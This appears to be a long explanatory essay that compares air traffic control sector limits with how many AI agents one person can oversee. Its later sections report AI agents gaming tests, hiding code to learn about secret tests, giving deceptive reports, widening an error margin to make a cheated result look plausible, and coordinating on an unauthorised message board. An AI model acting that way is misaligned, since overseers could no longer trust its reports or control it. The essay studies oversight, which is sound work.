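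The newsletter also includes a clearance from Atlanta to Los Angeles that consists of only eleven names and codes. One of them, HLYWD1, stands for an entire published arrival route into Los Angeles. Planners can design published routes so that, for instance, departures stay below arrivals until their paths have crossed. The controller then has to check that both aircraft are following their routes, but doesn't have to work out how to keep each pair apart.

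Altitude rules prevent other conflicts. Under the usual rule for level flight on instruments, aircraft heading roughly east cruise at odd thousands of feet and those heading roughly west at even thousands. Two airliners flying toward each other on the same route are therefore normally 1,000 feet apart without any action by a controller. The rule doesn't help with aircraft that are climbing or descending, or with two eastbound flights whose routes converge at the same altitude.

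Facilities set handoff conditions in letters of agreement. A letter might require all arrivals for one airport to cross the boundary at a named point, at 11,000 feet and 250 knots. If 30 such flights crossed every hour and each needed a 15-second phone call, the calls would take seven and a half minutes of each controller's time. With the letter, the controllers only need to speak about flights that can't meet the conditions.

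Part of the controller's job is then handling exceptions, which take more work per aircraft. The National Research Council describes a 1964 scheme by Arad that listed the proportions of standard and non-standard aircraft as separate factors in a controller's routine load. Exceptions also tend to happen at the same time. A storm across an arrival route can force every flight off it within a few minutes, just as pilots are asking for more help.

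The FAA wants to settle still more in advance. At a summit in April 2026, officials described simulating a day's flights to remove conflicts before departure, so that controllers could concentrate on exceptions, according to AVweb's *ATC Summit Features AI Push, Flags Modernization Funding Gap* (2026). This is still a plan, and GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026), a report from Congress's auditors, found in September that the FAA had no estimated date for starting or finishing the phase that includes new traffic software.

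### Hearing the usual answer

Routine can also lead people to hear what they expect. The aviation magazine Wings describes pilots who fly the same arrival several times a day and come to expect the same altitudes. When traffic forces the controller to assign a different altitude, a pilot may hear the usual one, and may not believe the mistake until someone plays back the recording. The pilot's readback should reveal the error, but the controller has just said the correct altitude and expects to hear it repeated. Wings warns that controllers are prone to this complacency too.

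A vague readback is therefore risky even when the pilot would probably have flown the right route. In AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes*, a controller describes seeing airliners leave their published departure routes and turn towards other traffic. Insisting on a full readback uses some of the time that the standard route saved.

Controllers also take shortcuts. Flight Safety Foundation (1997) summarises an analysis of nine hours of radio at three terminal facilities, in which 40 per cent of 2,500 parts of controllers' messages contained at least one communication error. Many of these errors were omitted key words, so the figure is a poor measure of how often pilots misunderstood. But a controller who regularly drops the word "heading" or "knots" gives the pilot one less chance to notice that a number doesn't make sense.

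### A clearance by text message

Datalink replaces some radio calls with text messages between the controller and one aircraft. A change of route in an American en route sector goes like this:

1. The controller prepares the new route on the workstation and sends it.
2. The crew read it on a cockpit display. If the display offers a "load" button, they press it to transfer the route to the flight computer, and then check the result.
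3. They accept the clearance, refuse it or answer "standby". After a "standby" they still have to accept or refuse.
4. The reply appears at the controller's workstation. If none comes, the controller has to call on the radio.

According to ALPA's *FAA En Route Domestic CPDLC*, guidance from an airline pilots' union, the reply in step 3 replaces the spoken readback, although clearances given by voice still need one. The crew can reread the text instead of remembering a long list of route points, and the controller doesn't have to listen for a wrong digit. But accepting a message takes only a button press, so it doesn't show the controller what the pilot understood, as a readback would.

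The basic American service covers frequency changes, altitudes, speeds, new routes and some requests from pilots. Centres with the fuller service will also be able to send holding instructions, approve detours around weather and add short advisories. L3Harris tells pilots to use voice for urgent weather requests, for a second detour, and whenever anything is unclear.

Controllers also still handle most low-altitude traffic by voice. The FAA doesn't guarantee general datalink coverage below 16,000 feet and has no plans to offer datalink at approach facilities. Terminal controllers therefore benefit least from text messages, even though their aircraft need the most radio time.

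### How much has datalink saved?

The American datalink rollout is years late. In January 2020, the FAA's *In-Service Decision Briefing* (2020) projected that the last en route centre would start using datalink in September 2021. Aviation Week's *Checklist* attributed later delays to the pandemic and incompatible equipment, but counted more than 5,900 equipped aircraft. By December 2024, datalink was running around the clock at 17 of the 20 centres, according to the FAA (2024). The basic service was then due to be finished by mid-2025 and the fuller one in late 2027.

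In August 2026 the fuller service was still spreading from centre to centre. The New York and Washington centres had temporarily switched off route messages, and Washington planned to resume them on 24 August. Digital delivery of departure clearances is further along, and NASA reports it at 72 American airports. The FAA is also testing an app that lets private and business pilots request these clearances by phone or tablet, and plans to offer it nationwide from 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *FAA Introduces Mobile Clearance For Pilots To Request Departure* (2026).

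The FAA's figures for the savings seem to be calculated more than measured. For departure clearances, it claimed 2.02 million minutes of radio time saved over 7.28 million flights by the end of 2019, and 5.95 million minutes over 21.34 million flights five years later. Both work out at about 17 seconds per flight, which suggests the FAA multiplied the number of flights by a fixed allowance.

The NextGen Advisory Committee's *En Route Data Communications* (2024), by an industry group that advises the FAA, repeats the programme's estimate that en route datalink avoided almost 1.6 million readback errors between May 2019 and June 2024. At Kansas City's error rate, avoiding that many errors would take about 208 million clearances. The FAA counted about nine million en route datalink flights by December 2024, so each would have needed an average of some 23 clearances by text. The programme probably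 assumed a higher error rate, closer to the 4 per cent that Prinzo and colleagues found. Controllers would also have corrected many of these errors.

The committee's own analysis used flight data to compare the distances that aircraft flew after receiving new routes by datalink and by voice. It found that flights rerouted by datalink flew 0.8 to 1.4 nautical miles less, which saved about 10 seconds per flight. The airlines it surveyed were cautiously positive, though some found the system time-consuming. Shorter flight paths don't show that controllers have less work or that a sector can accept more aircraft. The committee left other possible benefits, such as fewer restrictions on traffic, for later study.

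Before datalink arrived, researchers expected a large part of the saving to come from silent transfers, in which a crew acknowledges the new frequency by text, switches to it and listens, without checking in by voice. Controllers in parts of Australia, New Zealand and Canada had already worked this way for years. But the silent-transfer message that L3Harris announced in August 2026 covers only frequency changes under the same controller, so crews moving to a new sector still have to check in by voice.

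In the ten hours of Kansas City recordings, frequency changes tied up the radio for 70 minutes and check-ins for another 51. As a rough estimate, sending frequency changes by datalink to 60 per cent of flights would free about 42 minutes, or 7 per cent of the time. Silent transfers for the same flights would free about 31 minutes more. Lennertz and colleagues planned to repeat their analysis about a year after datalink started. The comparison would be better evidence than the FAA's totals because it would be based on the calls that crews and controllers actually made.

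A controller using text messages still has to decide what to send, prepare the message and watch for the answer. A capacity formula based on radio time, like Brazil's, would overstate how many more aircraft the controller could handle, because it would count all of the saved radio time as spare capacity.

### What controllers and pilots lose without voice

A text exchange can take longer than a spoken one. At Kansas City, crews began answering a spoken frequency change an average of eight seconds after the controller started the call. A busy crew may leave a text message unanswered for much longer, and the controller has to remember that it is still open. L3Harris attributes about a quarter of datalink problems to crews who fail to respond to certain messages. The controller then has to make the radio call anyway, after already spending time on the text.

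Crews can also mistake a missing reply for approval. When a pilot's request goes unanswered for seven and a half minutes, some Airbus displays alternate between "REMINDER" and "NO ATC REPLY". Some pilots have taken this for a clearance and changed their flight path. Like pilots who mishear an altitude, they were already expecting a particular answer.

Text-message equipment can introduce errors that voice doesn't have. The FAA's *En-Route CPDLC Participation List* (2026) describes a version of Boeing 737 software that, if another message is still open, can discard an instruction to contact the next controller without showing it to the pilot. Some flight computers load the wrong point when two places in their database share a name. Crews therefore have to check a loaded route on the map, which uses some of the time they saved by not typing it in.

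Reading a message also takes the controller's eyes off the radar display, which talking doesn't. Text doesn't convey tone of voice either. A hesitant or strained reply on the radio may prompt a controller to repeat an instruction or ask whether something is wrong, but an accepted text message looks the same whether the crew is confident or confused. Text does, however, remove the problems caused by strong accents and fast speech.

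Pilots on a shared frequency also hear what the controller tells everyone else. They can learn about turbulence ahead, or notice that another aircraft has permission to cross their path. The helicopter's crew at Washington missed the jet's change of runway because the two crews were on different frequencies. Datalink similarly keeps crews from hearing each other's instructions, because each message goes to only one aircraft. This stops another crew from accepting a message by mistake, but if the controller picks the wrong aircraft, no other pilot will see the message and question it.

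For these reasons, and because many aircraft and altitudes have no datalink, controllers will need voice for a long time. GAO reports that the FAA plans to modernise its voice radios nine years earlier than it first intended. Controllers also need enough free time on the frequency to take over by voice when datalink fails. If managers had raised a sector's capacity because its controllers could send text messages, a datalink failure would leave the controller with more aircraft than they could handle by voice.

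## How could a sector-style limit be worked out for a person directing AI agents?

In management, the span of control is the number of people one person can direct effectively. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents and calls it crucial to establish how many an expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. That number will vary with the goal and the field, much as a sector's capacity varies with its traffic. Most published suggestions so far are working rules from people who run coding agents.

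### Shifts, review rates and caps

Schwab (2026), in *You Trust Your Life to People You Quietly Look Down On*, compares a developer running three agents to a controller watching three radar screens. He had run several coding agents at once, and describes a tight chest and sleep that didn't restore him. For agents' riskier output, he proposes that two people supervise together for about two hours a day. They work on one part of the software without interruptions and check the design as well as the test results. They write handoff notes on unresolved risks and on when to undo a change, and they stop on time. Outside these sessions, low-risk output can go ahead, but high-risk output waits for the next one.

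This is stricter than air traffic control, where American controllers average about four hours a day on position. Schwab doesn't say how many agents the pair may run, and he has no measurements of developers to support the two hours.

Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, starts from computing instead. One sentence is enough to start an agent, but somebody has to check what it produces and reconcile it with the other agents' work. He therefore recommends running only as many agents as one person can review properly, which for most people is a "low single digit". He also advises reviewing several agents' work in one sitting, because returning to each task cold takes minutes. He suggests letting automated tests check whatever they can.

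Osmani supports this with Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that can't be divided limits how much extra processors can speed it up. If human judgement makes up a fifth of the work, adding agents can make the job at most five times as fast.

In *Your parallel Agent limit*, Osmani gives an example of a two-hour session with three agents, each producing work that he can review in 30 minutes. Doing the reviews within the session takes 90 of the 120 minutes, or 75 per cent. On a software company's website, Riedl allows three agents for an operator who has already completed a project that relied heavily on AI, and no more than five for anyone unless a second person handles the reviews. Riedl also limits supervision to four hours a day. Riedl's limits come from one company's practice, not from an experiment.

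The closest equivalent to a declared capacity comes from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government. It recommends that organisations set a maximum sustainable review load for each reviewer over a given period, with a separate figure for each level of risk. When the load exceeds the maximum, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers, much as a traffic manager can delay flights or open another sector. The report does not prescribe figures, so each organisation has to work out its own.

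*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses air traffic control as a worked example for an oversight template, in which organisations describe how people monitor a system, assess risks, decide and intervene. The template doesn't calculate how much oversight one person can do.

### Brazil's formula with agents instead of aircraft

The formula that Brazil uses for sectors, N = φT/(ητ), can serve as a first attempt at such a calculation. For agents, its terms would mean:

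- **N:** the number of agents that one person can direct at once
- **φ:** the share of the person's time available for interventions
- **T:** the average length of an agent's task
- **η:** the number of interventions per task, including the final review
- **τ:** the average length of an intervention

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 60 per cent of the person's time is available, tasks last 60 minutes, and each needs three interventions of 4 minutes:

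N = (0.60 × 60) / (3 × 4) = 36 / 12 = 3

The result depends heavily on how much supervision time grows as tasks get longer. If a four-hour task still needed only three interventions of 4 minutes each, one person could direct 12 agents. But a longer task usually produces more work to check. If review takes 10 minutes for every hour that an agent works, a four-hour task needs 40 minutes of review, and N = (0.60 × 240) / 40 = 3.6.

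| Length of task | N with 12 minutes of attention per task | N with 10 minutes per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3 | 3.6 |
| 4 hours | 12 | 3.6 |
| 8 hours | 24 | 3.6 |

The length of the task cancels out in the last column. Agents that can work alone for longer would therefore interrupt the person less often, but the person could direct more of them only if each hour of output also took less time to check.

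Even 10 minutes per agent-hour is enough only if most of the output goes unread. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a person concentrating can read 20 to 40. At those rates, a minute of an agent's writing takes 3.5 to 10 minutes to read. Agents also spend time running tests and looking things up, so the real ratio is lower, but a person who read every line might not keep up with even one agent.

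The number of interventions may not be fixed either. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models two coding agents that need input from the same person. An agent building a sales report, for example, might ask which time zone defines a business day, or try to find out for itself. If the agent has more work it can do without the answer, it may ask sooner, because it loses less time while it waits. The person then gets more questions.

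### Why not use all of the person's time?

Requests for help arrive at uneven intervals, so two agents sometimes need the person at once and one has to wait. The next table uses the same example, in which an agent works for 16 minutes on average between interventions of 4 minutes. It assumes that both times vary at random and that an agent stops while it waits.

| Agents | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for attention | Tasks finished per hour |
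|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 1.8 minutes | 2.7 |
| 5 | 80% | 5 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 97% | 13 minutes | 4.8 |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 60 minutes | 5.0 |

Each task takes 12 minutes of the person's time, so by Amdahl's law they can finish at most five an hour, however many agents they direct. Going from 5 agents to 20 adds only one task an hour and leaves the person no time to recover or think.

A busy person may also check less. In the queueing model of *Queue & AI* (2026), the best response to scarce attention is to let more low- and medium-risk output through unchecked and to spend less effort on the output that is still reviewed. Sperandio's controllers also switched to less demanding methods as traffic rose, but those methods still kept the aircraft apart. A reviewer who reads half as carefully may miss more errors. In the table, five tasks an hour with 20 agents is the maximum only if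 the person does not cut back on checking.

### When agents change the same files

Brazil's formula has no term for conflicts between aircraft, and the calculation so far treats each agent's task as separate. But when agents edit the same files, one may overwrite or contradict another's work. Among N agents, N(N − 1)/2 pairs could interfere, the same as for N aircraft.

Suppose each agent needs only 6 minutes of attention an hour, and the person has 36 minutes available. That would allow six agents if they never interfered. Now add 2 minutes an hour to reconcile the work of each pair:

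| Agents | Attention for individual agents | Pairs | Reconciling their work | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 minutes | 1 | 2 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 4 | 24 minutes | 6 | 12 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 6 | 36 minutes | 15 | 30 minutes | 66 minutes |

The limit falls from six agents to four, and six would need more than an hour of attention every hour. Similarly, a developer interviewed by Long and colleagues found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

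To avoid this, 11 of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed divided the work so that agents wouldn't touch each other's output. ParallelPilot, the tool the researchers built, looks for tasks that would change the same file and recommends running them in sequence. If planning removes all the overlap, the pairs no longer matter and the simple formula applies again.

Overlap doesn't always add much workload, though. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes a developer who runs three to eight agents, mostly in the same folder, and says he always returns to this arrangement because it gets things done fastest. The added workload per pair therefore has to be measured for each kind of work.

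### How many agents do people run?

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people who regularly run several coding agents. Eight usually ran three at once, and each person's maximum was generally between three and eight. One person also described sending small, isolated problems to 20 sessions in the cloud. The worked example also gave three, but its inputs were invented, so the match doesn't confirm the formula.

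The researchers then had 16 developers work on sets of six small tasks for up to 20 minutes, with and without ParallelPilot. The tool plans the work and shows which agents have finished or need an answer.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents used at once, on average | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Agents the developer expected to supervise comfortably in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |
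| Feeling of control, out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 |

The small rise in the feeling of control could easily be due to chance, and nine of the 16 participants found the output no easier to verify with the tool. The researchers checked that reported changes existed in the code, but they didn't ask participants to review the code systematically or measure how many errors participants missed. The experiment therefore shows that people can keep more agents busy, but it doesn't show that they can safely take responsibility for more agents' work.

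Other reports from 2026 give larger numbers. In July, Sumner described about 50 workflows under one engineer. The engineer could be supervising them well if few needed decisions, or hardly supervising them if most results were accepted unread. The madewithlove blog post *mental capacity is a bottleneck* makes this point with an imaginary controller who gets an AI assistant and goes from handling 20 aircraft to 50, then 100, then 200. The software can handle each increase, but no human has ever managed as many as 200.

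He and colleagues reported in July that pull requests per developer had doubled. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, so the count measures output. It doesn't show how many agents each developer directed, how long they spent on each change, or how many faulty changes they approved.

In September, about 30,000 agents were running at once on one Anthropic platform. Working out the load on each person also requires the number of people directing the agents. With 10,000 people, for instance, each would have directed an average of three agents.

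The same month, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had intervened in over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. These tasks therefore averaged more than 0.5 interventions each, but the figure doesn't show how long the help took or whether people missed errors. It also leaves out failed tasks, some of which earlier help might have saved.

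Researchers have rarely measured a supervisor's workload with very large numbers of machines, but an American research programme did so with military robots. *GURU* (2026) reports that one person supervised 100 robots, but that the person's measured workload repeatedly crossed a threshold for overload. A person can evidently direct 100 machines for a while, but a limit based on this result would have to be lower than 100.

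### What would have to be measured?

The formula needs intervention rates from real work. *SWE-chat* (2026) shows little change, in coding sessions from January to September 2026, in how often users interrupted or objected to an agent, or in how often agents stopped by themselves. Better models didn't obviously reduce the need for intervention, though users may have given them harder tasks. These rates are shares of conversational turns, so they would have to be converted into interventions per hour. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 68 per cent of deployed systems run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, but a step can take a second or several minutes.

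Review times are harder to measure because a quick approval may mean that the case was easy or that the reviewer was careless. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the basic condition as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs to review in a period, L is the time needed to review each one properly, and C is the reviewer's available time. With Riedl's limit of four hours a day, a reviewer has 1,200 minutes in a five-day week, which is enough for 100 outputs if a proper review takes 12 minutes.

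Suppose one output in ten contains an error and a proper review catches 80 per cent of the errors. The agents then double their output, so the reviewer has only 6 minutes for each item and catches half of the errors.

| Per week | 12-minute reviews | 6-minute reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 100 | 200 |
| Errors | 10 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 8 | 10 |
| Errors missed | 2 | 10 |

A manager who counted only the errors caught would think review had improved, although five times as many errors got through. The fall from 80 to 50 per cent is invented, but there is evidence for the general effect. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who got fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely on average to be valid.

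Less accurate reviewers also increase the amount of review needed. Suppose an agent is right 70 per cent of the time on its own, cases come out right 90 per cent of the time after review, and the target is 80 per cent. Reviewing half of the cases is enough. If overload reduces the reviewers' success to 80 per cent, they have to review every case. In the more detailed analysis in *READY or Not* (2026), the same drop raised the share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points on average.

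The errors reviewers miss at different loads are therefore the most important measurement, and reviewers' confidence can't replace it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed defects because their generic checks couldn't reveal them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate.

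Reid and colleagues propose a more direct test. An organisation inserts known errors into real work, counts how many the reviewers catch, and compares this with how many people find when they have enough time. To set a limit on agents, it could repeat the test with two, three, four and six agents per person and choose a number below the point where detection starts to fall. The test would need to cover several hours of a working day, because a reviewer who catches most errors in the first 20 minutes may be much less careful in the third hour. The organisation would also need to repeat it when the work changes, since a limit found with agents on separate tasks would be too high for agents that edit the same files.

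## Where does the comparison between aircraft and AI agents fail?

Brazil's formula can be applied to agents as easily as to aircraft, but doing so assumes that agents stay on their tasks about as reliably as aircraft stay on their routes, and that the person supervising them can tell when one hasn't. Neither assumption is safe. Agents are easier to supervise in some other ways, mainly because most of them can stop.

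### Aircraft are easier to predict

An airliner can't stop in the air, and physics limits how quickly it can turn or climb. Its crew has filed a route and must follow the controller's instructions. If it is flying 10 knots faster than the controller thinks, it will be only about 0.17 nautical miles (10 ÷ 60) ahead of where the controller expects it after a minute.

An agent can take any step its tools allow. If someone asks it to fix a bug, it might change one line, rewrite the surrounding code or install new software. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted, and that "mission creep" is common. This is a blogger's judgement, based partly on other users' reactions, and he gives no figure for how often mission creep happens.

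An AI agent's closest equivalent to a flight plan is a written plan that the person approves before the agent starts. Friedrichsen says in *AI and the ironies of automation* that these plans often run to more than 50 or 100 lines, all in the same confident tone. Most are fine, so a reader easily misses the occasional one with a serious error in the middle. The clearance from Atlanta to Los Angeles, by contrast, had eleven names and codes, each with a fixed meaning.

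Permissions are a better answer than plans. An agent with no access to the customer database can't delete it, whatever it decides to do. If the permissions are tight enough and work, the supervisor only needs to know the worst the agent could do. But an agent with few permissions can't do much of the work.

### An aircraft comes with a pilot

American drone rules show how much a controller depends on pilots. According to *GURU*, a person needs a waiver to fly, or be the pilot in command of, more than one small drone at a time. An American controller is allowed to handle a dozen airliners because each has a crew. Many airliners also carry collision-avoidance equipment that works without the controller, as the two aircraft at Überlingen did.

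One could reply that an agent is its own pilot. *GURU* describes an approach in which each drone avoids collisions and coordinates with the others by itself, while a person sets goals and limits, handles exceptions and authorises important actions. Similarly, a coding agent runs tests and corrects many of its own mistakes.

That is a fair reply for routine work. But a pilot is also a second person who has to question a heading that seems wrong, whereas an agent that misread the request at the start will probably check its work against the same misreading.

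### How often do agents finish the job?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be before a model becomes unlikely to complete it. It times human experts on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the experts took. The model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths, measured in expert time, at which its predicted chances of success are 50% and 80%.

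In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model's 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes, a figure that Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026) credits to the academic Ethan Mollick. The tasks the model can complete with 80% reliability are therefore less than a fifth as long as those it can complete with 50% reliability.

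Even an 80 per cent success rate is low for someone directing several agents. If five agents each work on a three-hour task and fail independently, all five succeed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. Extending a curve through Mythos's two values gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, but that is hardly better than a guess. The curve assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of the time they take humans increases. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, which is where the extended curve would have to be accurate.

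The horizon measures how long a task takes a *person*, not how long an agent can work alone. METR says that agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete, so a three-hour horizon can't serve as T, the length of an agent's task, in Brazil's formula.

Success rates on real work look lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents complete research tasks on their own.

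| Work | Time a person would need | Success |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 50% |
| METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview | About 3 hours | 80% |
| OpenAI's research tasks, October 2026 | 2 to 4 hours | 46% |
| OpenAI's research tasks, October 2026 | 4 to 8 hours | 35% |

The models are different, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, OpenAI's agents already fail more than half the time on tasks of two to four hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that projections based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. His argument is stronger on how reliable agents are than on how fast their reliability is improving, because researchers may give better models harder work. OpenAI warns of this, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно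 выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run its models. One person might comfortably supervise ten agents monitoring training runs, but ten agents writing that code would probably produce more failures than one person could sort out.

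METR's newest results point the same way. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published them on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. The research organisation Epoch AI also tried six models on its own staff's work. None met its standard for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

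### Nobody can measure quality in miles

Radar shows whether two aircraft are 5 miles apart without relying on the crews' judgment, and software can monitor the distance continuously. Automated tests can similarly check an agent's code, but they cover only part of what makes the work good. METR found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

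In one of METR's new tasks, models designed AI evaluations for its researchers to score. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Judging them took experts' time, which a person directing many agents lacks.

A test can also stop measuring quality if the agent finds another way to pass it. A crew that is 3 miles from another aircraft can't make the controller's radar show 5, but AI agents have found ways to cheat on tests. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests. In another task, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup, and the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

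The difference is smaller for work that has its own reliable check. If an agent converts a company's accounts to a new format, a separate program can confirm that every total still matches. A person could safely direct more agents on such work than on reports whose value only an expert can judge.

### An agent's report is not a readback

When a crew reads back an instruction, the controller learns what they understood and can then see on radar whether they are following it. An agent's final report comes after the work is done, and the supervisor can't verify it without looking at the work itself. For example, an agent may correctly report that all tests pass when they pass only because it changed them.

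A summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) says that at least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. It also counts deceptive behaviour in about 25 of 44 incidents, five of which could have fooled users even on closer review. The 44 incidents were all cases of misbehaviour, so that proportion does not measure how often ordinary reports are deceptive. The 16 per cent figure is more worrying for a supervisor, because those runs had counted as successes. In a case from Anthropic's documents, an agent widened the margin of error around a result it had obtained by cheating, so that the result would look plausible.

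Controllers also have to take some reports on trust. An agent's report is more like the Washington instructor pilot's claim to have the jet in sight, which the controller had no way to check, than like a readback. The collision that followed makes aviation a poor precedent for accepting unverified reports from many agents at once.

A supervisor can check an agent's work from its log, but this takes time. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for signs of cheating in its test runs, and several people then review the suspicious ones. An evaluation of about 1,000 runs takes at least one to two weeks, including the technical work. Someone supervising four agents on a deadline will read far less of the logs.

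### Copies can make the same mistake

Aircraft mostly need help at different times and for different reasons. Agents in a fleet are often copies of one model, so an instruction that misleads one copy may mislead them all.

Suppose ten agents each have a 5 per cent chance of needing urgent help in any given hour. If their problems are independent, three or more agents need help in about 1 per cent of hours. If their problems always occur together, all ten need help in 5 per cent of hours. The average number of requests is the same in both cases, so a formula based on averages would allow the same number of agents.

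Shared mistakes also weaken the usual remedy of having one agent check another. If an agent makes an error in 10 per cent of its tasks and a second agent catches 80 per cent of those errors, errors remain in 2 per cent of tasks. But if half of the errors come from a misconception that both agents share, the checker misses that half and catches 80 per cent of the rest, so errors remain in 6 per cent of tasks.

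Copies can also act together. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately used an unauthorised message board, where agents coordinated activity outside their assigned task (Greenblatt, 2026, summarising Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). A capacity formula has no term for such coordination, because the conflict term in the sector equation assumes that aircraft get in each other's way by accident.

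Aviation also has problems that affect many aircraft at once, such as storms and software faults. But forecasters can usually predict storms, and traffic managers can reduce traffic beforehand. Using models from different companies would reduce shared failures among agents to the extent that the models make different mistakes, which someone would have to test.

### Most agents can wait

Most agents can stop halfway through a task and continue the next morning, but an airliner that can't land has to keep flying and eventually runs out of fuel. In the earlier example with 20 agents, each agent waited about an hour for attention. A wait that long would be disastrous for aircraft, but for agents it mostly wastes time. An overloaded supervisor can also pause seven of eight agents to deal with the eighth, whereas a controller has to keep all the aircraft apart while solving one crew's problem.

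Friedrichsen makes a similar comparison with industrial plants, where an operator may have only seconds to act. He notes that office work is rarely so urgent, but that employers who expect superhuman speed can put their staff under similar pressure. The advantage therefore depends on employers allowing staff to let agents sit idle.

Logging and copying also help. A person can read back through an agent's commands to find where it went wrong, or let it try a risky change on a copy of the project first. They can also run the task again, though this doesn't always help. In an example from METR, a GPT-5 agent given tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning was useful only for the tasks with mixed results, and only if someone could recognise a successful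 attempt.

Pausing an agent does not undo an email it has sent, a payment it has made or the deletion of data that nobody had backed up. Pausing can also cause damage. If an agent stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases, some records may be in both and others in neither.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* explains that a person can intervene only if they understand that something is wrong and have the means to change it. A pause button provides the means, but the person still has to notice the problem in time, and agents work quickly.

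A supervisor can require an agent to stop and ask before any step that nobody can undo. Controllers have no option as convenient, because an aircraft can't wait just above the runway while someone decides whether it should land. But each time the agent stops to ask, it adds an intervention, which raises η in Brazil's formula and lowers the number of agents one person can supervise. The supervisor also has to read each request carefully, or they will approve the agent's mistakes.

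### Who trains, investigates and holds back the work?

Controllers must qualify for a particular area or airport before they work its traffic alone. Access to agents is much less restricted. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI's Noam Brown advertised GPT-6.2 Astra as costing $20 a month. Friedrichsen had not seen anyone trained to direct others before being left alone with a fleet of agents. His experience may not be typical, but he makes a good argument for training. As agents improve, more of the remaining problems will be rare and unfamiliar, and supervisors will have less practice.

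Aviation researchers are already assessing AI agents formally. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), co-written by a working controller from London, tests such agents with a regulated assessment framework. No system in operation yet makes the controller's decisions, so the agents are being tested before they handle any real traffic.

The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, but an amendment postponed the duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. *Keeping an Eye on AI* observes that proposals for human oversight typically don't specify what it should involve. Requiring an overseer also doesn't limit how many agents that person may oversee.

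Independent investigation of AI incidents is also at an early stage. The NTSB spent a year on the Washington collision. After the July incident, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could redact their report, but they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report noted. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had stricter terms, because OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published.

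METR has since called for independent root-cause investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these should establish whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address it. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. A LessWrong commenter responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, required by law if companies refuse. Companies that the NTSB investigates can't approve the wording of the NTSB's reports.

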